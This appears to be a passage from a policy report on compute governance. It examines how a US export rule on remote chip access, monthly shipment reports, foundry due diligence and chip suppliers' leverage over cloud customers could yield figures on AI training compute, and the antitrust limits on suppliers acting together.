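It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by separate restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies rent 300 H100s each, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. Operators can't work out which contracts require a licence without an answer, and the easiest way to be safe is to add up everything.

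### Who uses the chips, not how much they compute

The rule covers who uses the capacity, but not whether they used it for a training run or how much compute the run took. An operator could therefore comply fully without knowing whether a customer had passed 10^25 FLOP.

A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. For the H100 in a 16-bit format, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In an 8-bit format, the chip is twice as fast but uses half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. This avoids the ambiguity over number formats in Biden's 2023 order. The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with each having a little over twice the H100's TPP.

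At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need about 385 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 2,900 H100s, nearly four times the rule's limit.

The threshold is therefore low compared with those in laws about the largest models, but a company could still do a serious training run without reaching it. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s, stay just below 12 million TPP and match the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about five months.

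The table compares invented customers that all rent H100s. Those that train models run the chips at 40% utilisation. The table assumes that any chips abroad are going to a data center that serves only the customer renting them.

| Customer and use | Capacity in TPP | Training compute | Above 12 million TPP for a restricted company? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company trains on 700 chips for 18 months | 11 million | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes |
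| Chinese company trains on 1,000 chips for a week | 16 million | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Chinese company runs a chatbot on 10,000 chips for a year | 158 million | None | Yes | No |
| Chinese company trains on 3,000 chips for 100 days | 47 million | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, just |
| French company trains for itself on 100,000 chips for 100 days | 1.6 billion | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |

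The last row matters most to anyone who hopes to get compute figures from the rule. The French run is by far the largest, and the supplier would learn from its questions only that the customer was French. If the French company had no restricted customers of its own, nobody would have to tell BIS how large the run was.

An official would need hours of use as well as capacity to estimate training compute. To follow the rule, an operator must track how much TPP its restricted customers can use, and it already has their hours for billing. If BIS also asked for those hours, and whether the customer was training a model, it could calculate an upper limit on training compute for every restricted customer above the threshold.

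### The monthly reports

One part of the rule requires regular reports on shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send the covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and BIS receives monthly reports.

Each report identifies:

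- the companies in the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP
- the number of items
- the date of the transaction

The report is due by the first business day of the following month, so chips shipped on 30 November must be reported within a day. Law firms differ on who must file it. Morrison Foerster says the company that exports or transfers the chips must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American recipients must. The exporter seems the more natural choice, since the report's fields describe a sale.

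These reports will give BIS a partial register of chips in five countries, with legal force that OHGOOD's register would lack. If they show that an American cloud provider received 20,000 H100s in Malaysia, an official can calculate that those chips could perform at most about 6.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The official still wouldn't know whether the provider had rented them to one developer or to 500 companies running chatbots. The reports also leave out months without shipments, when most of the training happens.

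The design shows how a government can get companies to report without ordering them to. A supplier that doesn't want to file monthly reports can apply for a licence instead. Most will presumably prefer to report, because an application takes time and BIS can refuse it. A government could offer developers the same choice by granting faster licences to data centers whose customers report their training compute.

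### An earlier rule for foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already applied a similar presumption near the top of the chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 16 January 2025, covers foundries and the companies that package and test chips for them. These companies must presume that any advanced logic chip they handle is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise.

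The rule originally offered three ways to overcome the presumption, according to a later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). One requires the chip's designer to have approved or authorised status with BIS, and the other two rely on a trusted manufacturer vouching for the finished chip's characteristics. The November 2026 rule removes two of these options for designers in China and certain other countries, including the five with the new licence requirement, so these designers generally need approved or authorised status. In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for applying for approval to 31 December.

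The agency says it wrote the 2025 rule partly in response to requests for additional due-diligence procedures. That makes sense, because a foundry that risks punishment for supplying the wrong customer would rather have a list of approved designers than guess. Cloud providers similarly complained that the KYC proposal of January 2024 did not define how large a model had to be to be covered.

A foundry can report who designed a chip and how many it made. It can't report training compute, because no developer has used the chip yet. Its records would be most useful as the starting count for a register of chips.

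### Can export law carry a compute figure?

The legal basis for the November rule is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to its export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. A data-center operator could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the authority.

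BIS now says that supplying chips abroad to provide computing to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deals "contestable". The duty on companies that ship chips is probably less open to legal challenge than the duty on operators that only rent them out, because export law has always controlled shipments.

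Foreign governments may also resist. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. American law could require a Norwegian operator to ask a Chinese customer questions that China forbids the customer to answer. The presumption would then count against the customer even if it had nothing to hide.

If BIS wanted compute figures, it could most easily start with export licences. It could approve an application on condition that the data center report each restricted customer's chip-hours and, for training runs, the estimated total in FLOP. The January 2024 proposal already contained most of the necessary fields. Such a condition would give BIS figures for Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, but not for a developer training in Texas on chips that never left the country. Export law doesn't cover that developer's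 use of its chips, so a duty to report it would have to come from a contract, a buyer's condition or a different law.

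## How much leverage do suppliers have over their customers?

A supplier can get its customers to report training compute if they would rather report than buy elsewhere, and if it can do without those who refuse. In 2026, AI chips and rented capacity were so scarce that most buyers would probably have accepted this condition, but suppliers had much less reason to impose it. Under pressure from the US government, Nvidia reportedly set strict conditions for its customers that year to limit Chinese companies' access to its chips, but no news report mentions a request for compute figures.

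### Two comparisons

A buyer accepts a reporting condition if reporting is less of a burden than switching to another supplier. Reporting takes staff time and carries some risk that a rival will see the figures. Switching can mean waiting months for other chips or paying more for them. A developer that leaves Nvidia also has to adapt programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. If reporting costs a developer $5 million and switching costs $150 million (both invented figures), the developer will accept the condition.

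The supplier keeps to the condition if it gains more than it expects to lose in business. If there is a 10% chance of losing a customer worth $2 billion in profit over two years, the expected loss is $200 million. A supplier that gets only goodwill in return, worth perhaps $50 million, should drop the condition. A government can increase the gain by threatening the supplier with something worse if it drops the condition. A shortage reduces the loss, because the supplier soon finds another buyer. All the figures in the table are invented.

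| Situation | Expected loss | Gain from the condition | Does the supplier keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government pressure and no shortage | $200 million | $50 million in goodwill | No |
| Without the condition, a 10% risk of export restrictions that would cost $5 billion | $200 million | $550 million | Yes |
| A shortage, with a new buyer after three months | $25 million | $50 million in goodwill | Yes |

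In the shortage, the supplier would lose only three months of profit, or $250 million, so at a 10% chance, its expected loss is $25 million.

Whether a customer leaves depends on how it compares the cost of leaving with the cost of complying. A developer that says it would pay $150 million to avoid a $5 million task is probably bluffing or has something to hide. The customers most likely to leave are therefore those a regulator would most want to know about.

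An expected loss of $200 million matters more to some suppliers than to others. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so $200 million would be about 0.3% of that profit. CoreWeave (2026), the specialist cloud provider, reported operating income of $207 million for the quarter that ended in September, so the same loss would equal nearly all of that income.

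### Nvidia's list of approved buyers

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips. Nair writes in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* that Nvidia drew up a "white list" of companies that had passed tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia's staff visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the people using the chips. More than half of its previous customers failed the first review, many of them "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in AI. Companies that failed can apply again after making changes.

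The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

If the report is right, Nvidia used about as much leverage as a chip maker has. A company that failed the checks got no chips, and the chance to reapply gave it a reason to change its business rather than look for another supplier. The cost to Nvidia seems to have been small. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses were $47.5 billion in the quarter to October, up 18% from the previous quarter. But that figure is worldwide, so it doesn't show how much Asian business Nvidia gave up. The companies it removed may also have been small buyers.

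The Financial Times reported that Nvidia tightened its checks after pressure from Washington, and that the Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing. Nvidia also had good reason to fear stricter export rules if its chips kept reaching China, as in the table's second row. So while the white list is good evidence of what Nvidia can demand from customers, it is weak evidence that Nvidia would demand anything without government pressure or support.

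### The 51% condition

On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that the condition applies only to new contracts and that Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction. Nvidia's sales force and regional teams reportedly passed on the instruction verbally. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the condition applies worldwide and dates from the summer.

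The Financial Times report that Nvidia ordered data centre clients to reduce their exposure to China relies on five unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to the news agency AFP. Its statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, says that US policy encourages cloud providers "to win business everywhere they can". Taken literally, that is an argument against the condition. Nobody has published a list of providers that accepted or refused the condition.

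Nvidia can quietly change or drop an unwritten condition, and a court would have no document to examine. But a cloud provider can't prove what it agreed to, and two sales teams may describe the same condition differently. A duty to report compute would have to be in writing, because the parties would need to agree on what to count.

Even the 51% condition is ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators would have to track how much of their business is Chinese. They could measure it in revenue, chips or chip-hours, and get different answers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 H100s and rents 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer. The provider meets the condition if its business is measured in chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, enough to pass the threshold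 in California's law. Nvidia would learn only that the provider was at 49%. The export rule that followed two weeks later limits the amount of computing power rather than the share, so the same deal would need a licence under it.

Nvidia may have chosen a restriction that would drive away few customers. A provider with no Chinese customers loses nothing, but Udinmwen quotes one provider in Singapore as saying it would "definitely hurt business". Evading such limits can also be profitable. Udinmwen mentions a markup of $2.8 million on Nvidia hardware in China, and Stan puts the value of the servers in the Super Micro smuggling case at about $2.5 billion. The risk of prison didn't stop such sales, so a verbal instruction from a salesperson probably won't either.

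The 51% condition and the list of approved buyers both came while the US government was trying to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through third countries. Neither measure would show how much compute went into a model. Nvidia's staff already visit data centers and talk to users, so they could get much closer to estimating this by also asking how many chips the largest customer uses, for how many hours, and whether it is training a model.

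### Rival chips

Nvidia's rivals supplied about a third of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google and Amazon design chips and rent them out through their own clouds, while AMD sells its chips on the open market. Some developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A developer that has already adapted its software to different chips can move work between suppliers fairly cheaply, so Nvidia has less leverage over it than over a company that has only used CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform.

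Specialist cloud providers are in a much weaker position. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* states that all of the company's AI chips come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts require Nvidia chips. CoreWeave buys its equipment through individual purchase orders and has no long-term contracts that guarantee supply, so a supplier can raise its prices or stop selling once it has filled an order. Nvidia could therefore attach a reporting condition to the next order, and CoreWeave would have to accept it or risk breaking its promises to its customers.

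Huawei matters most in China. Stan reports that Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers in late 2025 to help domestic suppliers. A reporting condition on Nvidia's chips would give Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic ones, as their government already wants. In its statement about the 51% condition, Nvidia warned that if the world's clouds relied on foreign-made chips, the models and applications would be foreign too. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the risk exists. Even a small reporting burden, repeated over thousands of orders, could help Huawei or AMD win some of them.

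Suppliers can impose light demands much more easily than heavy ones, because buyers can switch to rival chips but would have to rebuild their software. Few developers would do that to avoid sending a FLOP total to a government office. They might if they had to send Nvidia their training plans, or if they expected the report to lead a government to block the run.

### Customers with their own data centers

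Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. According to Tom's Hardware, $60.1 billion of that, or 56%, came from "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies. As an illustration, if five companies bought equal amounts, each would spend about $12 billion a quarter. At Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8%, each would bring Nvidia about $36 billion of gross profit a year. Even a 1% chance of losing one of them for a year would be an expected loss of $360 million in gross profit for Nvidia.

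Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can also credibly threaten to leave Nvidia, because they all design their own AI chips. None of them could replace Nvidia quickly, but each could move its next large order elsewhere. A specialist provider can't do this if its contracts specify Nvidia's chips.

A chip maker such as Nvidia also loses some leverage once it delivers its chips. The chips keep working if the buyer breaks a promise, so Nvidia can only threaten to withhold future deliveries. That threat may be enough for now, because training compute is growing so fast that a developer that stopped buying chips for long would soon fall behind. If growth slowed, a company with plenty of chips could ignore the threat for years. A cloud provider keeps its leverage because it can cut off a customer at any time.

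When Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings, no outside cloud provider can set conditions. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, has some leverage over Google, as do the companies that manufacture the chips and those that supply memory and other parts.

### Cloud providers with a few large customers

In 2026, cloud customers had few alternatives. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that it could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Rental prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips, including the H100's, had risen by 30% to 50% in one quarter. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter.

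Together, those two increases come to 37.5%, which would add about $52 million to a training run that had cost $140 million. The staff time for a compute report would probably cost well under $1 million a year, so a customer willing to pay the higher price would be unlikely to leave over the report. But a provider with leverage over its customers will usually use it to raise prices, because a reporting condition brings in no money.

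A supplier's leverage also depends on the customer. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or $3.4 billion out of $5.1 billion. CoreWeave warns investors that its customers may build their own infrastructure or choose not to renew. It had about $47 billion of debt in November 2026, and its interest costs were four times its operating income, so a lender would not want it to annoy Microsoft. CoreWeave could insist on a reporting condition in a start-up's contract, but Microsoft could probably have the clause removed.

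CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft should decrease as other large contracts begin. In September 2025, OpenAI placed an order worth up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031, and Meta initially committed up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031. CoreWeave would then depend on three or four very large customers instead of one. Losing any one of them would do less damage, but each would still be large enough to negotiate its own terms.

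Signed contracts also limit what a provider can change. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts it has already signed, was $104.2 billion at the end of June 2026. By the end of September it was $132.5 billion, about ten times the revenue the company expected for the whole year. These customers can't easily leave, but CoreWeave can't add a reporting duty to their contracts unless they agree. A condition for new contracts, like Nvidia's 51% rule, would not apply to any of these existing ones.

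CoreWeave is signing new contracts quickly, though. Its backlog grew by $28.3 billion in those three months, even after it earned $3.7 billion in revenue, most of which presumably came out of the backlog. It must therefore have added roughly $32 billion of new commitments, about a quarter of the backlog at the end of the period. If it kept signing at that rate, a condition that started with new contracts would cover a large part of its business within a year or two. The condition should start during the shortage, because customers will have more choice once supply catches up.

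### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Nvidia, CoreWeave's main chip supplier, owned close to 13% of the company in August 2026, according to Fortune. A stake of that size would be worth about $4.1 billion at CoreWeave's market value of $31.6 billion on the day after its November results. CoreWeave's chief executive expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of the company's spending in 2027.

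A supplier that invests in a customer has more ways to require reporting than one that only sells to it. A chip maker that helps finance a data center could write compute reporting into the financing agreement, and the requirement would last as long as the financing. It could also ask for the figures as a shareholder, though a company has to be careful about giving one shareholder information that the others don't get.

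But a supplier that invests in a customer has more to lose. If a reporting condition drove customers away from CoreWeave and its shares fell by 10%, Nvidia would lose about $410 million on its stake, on top of any lost chip sales. An investor might also check the companies it partly owns less strictly. A rival cloud provider that failed Nvidia's checks would want to know whether CoreWeave had faced the same ones.

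Some suppliers also invest in developers. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic and provide it with chips. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. If Microsoft threatened to stop serving Anthropic over a missing report, Anthropic would know that carrying out the threat would put Microsoft's own investment and a very large order at risk.

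In AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI, the customer had more leverage. AMD agreed to supply chips for several large data centers and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if the project met certain targets. OpenAI is less likely to leave because it shares in AMD's success. But because AMD offered shares to win OpenAI's business, it is in no position to add conditions OpenAI doesn't want.

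### Suppliers that see only their direct buyer

A supplier can impose a condition only on companies it knows about, and a chipmaker may not sell directly to the companies that use its chips. All of CoreWeave's AI chips are Nvidia's, but its three largest suppliers accounted for 23%, 20% and 17% of its purchases in 2025. The passage of its annual report that gives these figures doesn't name the suppliers. Some are probably server makers that put Nvidia's chips into finished machines, so CoreWeave may have bought many of its chips from them rather than from Nvidia.

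It can be just as unclear who the end user is. Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and sells capacity to others, so CoreWeave may see a very large job without knowing whose model it is. Nvidia has reportedly tried to look past the direct buyer by interviewing end users. But interviews are expensive and record only what someone said on one day, and another company could be using the same chips a month later.

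### What one supplier may demand and several may not

Competition law treats a supplier that sets its own terms very differently from several suppliers that agree on them. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a manufacturer may generally announce its conditions in advance and refuse to sell to anyone who won't meet them. Nvidia could therefore probably decide alone to sell only to cloud providers that report their largest customers to a government office.

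A dominant company has less freedom to set terms. US law forbids it to use its terms to shut out rivals. EU law also forbids it to impose unfair terms or to treat similar customers differently without a good reason. EU courts usually take a market share above 50% as a strong sign of dominance. Nvidia's 66% share of installed AI capacity is high enough to make this a legal concern for the company, though its share of a legally defined market could be different.

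If Nvidia required customers to report all their training runs to it, it would learn how much work they were doing on chips from Google and AMD. It could then offer discounts to customers who were about to leave, or punish those who had. Having customers report directly to a government office would carry much less risk. The requirement should also apply to every customer above the same size threshold, including CoreWeave.

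An agreement among suppliers carries much more legal risk. If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon agreed to refuse to supply chips to any developer that didn't report, the condition would be very effective because customers would have almost nowhere else to go. For the same reason, a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone.

The Supreme Court ruled on a similar scheme in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, checked its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. The Court found the boycott unlawful, even though the designers argued that copying was wrong and that they were only protecting themselves.

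Good intentions might not be a legal defence for a compute agreement either. In 1978, a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that as a defence. US courts now examine the effects of many joint arrangements before condemning them, and a reporting condition does far less harm to competition than a ban on bidding. The suppliers might therefore win, but customers who sued them could claim three times their losses.

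Some kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Suppliers could help write a public standard for counting compute, as long as each decides for itself whether to require it. They could also jointly ask Congress for a law, since US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. If AMD read about Nvidia's condition in a newspaper and decided by itself to copy it, that alone would not be an illegal agreement. The decision would look much more suspect if executives from the two companies had discussed it beforehand, even informally.

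Informal support from officials does not make an agreement legal. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that the government had known about their price-fixing scheme, holding that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The Commerce Department's reported backing for Nvidia's white list would therefore not protect a joint list by Nvidia and AMD.

In the United States, formal permission could come in several ways:

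- Congress could require every supplier to impose the condition, or exempt an agreement to do so.
- Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.
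- The Justice Department can state in a "business review letter" that it doesn't currently intend to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing.

Section 708 seems the best fit if Congress doesn't act, because the Biden administration already argued that information about large training runs matters for national defence. Critics objected to that argument in 2024 and would probably do so again.

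In the EU, an agreement that restricts competition can still be legal if it passes four tests. It must produce economic or technical benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in the market. Suppliers would still compete on price and speed, so they could probably pass the last test. The first is harder to pass, because early warning for a regulator isn't an ordinary economic benefit. Companies normally judge for themselves whether they pass. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but the guidance doesn't bind the courts. An EU law that required each supplier to collect proof of reporting would be much safer than an agreement, because the competition rules don't cover conduct that the law leaves companies no choice about.

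### Who has the power and who has the knowledge

The foundry, the chip designer and the cloud provider each have a different mix of power and information.

| Supplier | How hard it is for customers to leave | What weakens its position | What it knows about a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry (TSMC) | Very hard, because moving a chip means redesigning it for another factory | A few chip designers provide much of its business | Who designed the chips and how many it made |
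| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Very hard for specialist clouds, easier for companies with their own chips | Hyperscalers make up over half of its data-center sales | Its direct buyers, and some end users if it visits them |
| Large cloud provider (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | Hard during a shortage, though big developers often use several | It invests in developers or competes with them | The customer, its chip-hours and its largest jobs |
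| Specialist cloud provider (CoreWeave) | Hard for small customers during a shortage, easier for the largest | A few customers and a lot of debt | Much the same, unless its customer rents the chips to somebody else |

Along most of the supply chain, the companies with the most power know the least about training. Nearly all AI chips pass through TSMC, but it finishes its work months before a training run starts. Memory makers also have considerable power. By October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and Tom's Hardware attributes most of that increase to multiyear memory contracts. Committing so much money in advance suggests that Nvidia badly needs these suppliers. Yet memory makers know even less than TSMC about how their product is used, because they may not know which chip the memory will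 be paired with.

CoreWeave is at the other end. It can see a customer's chip-hours but could hardly afford to lose its largest customer.

The large cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold much of the world's AI compute, have large businesses outside AI to fall back on, and can see how much compute their customers use. They could therefore impose a reporting condition and check the answers. Lack of motive is a bigger obstacle than lack of power or information, because they make money from the developers they would question. Developers might also suspect them of using the condition to learn about competing models.

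A chip designer could make cloud providers report on their customers without seeing the reports itself. Nvidia could refuse new orders above, say, 10,000 chips from any cloud provider that didn't send a government office the names and chip-hours of its largest customers. Nvidia would check only that the office had issued a receipt. A specialist cloud provider would almost certainly accept, because filing a form is a much smaller burden than losing its supply of chips. It could also explain to a customer such as Microsoft that every other provider buying from Nvidia had to ask the same questions.

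If Nvidia made reporting training compute a condition of sale, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse. Nvidia probably wouldn't risk a dispute with its biggest buyers over this unless the US government gave it an incentive, for example by granting faster export licences to chip makers that impose the condition.

TSMC is the only company in the table that could apply the same pressure through the supply of both Google's own chips and Nvidia's. It would have to require each chip designer to report its own training runs and to impose the same requirement on its customers. TSMC couldn't tell whether the reports were true, but it could ask for a receipt showing that they had been filed before it accepted the designer's next order.
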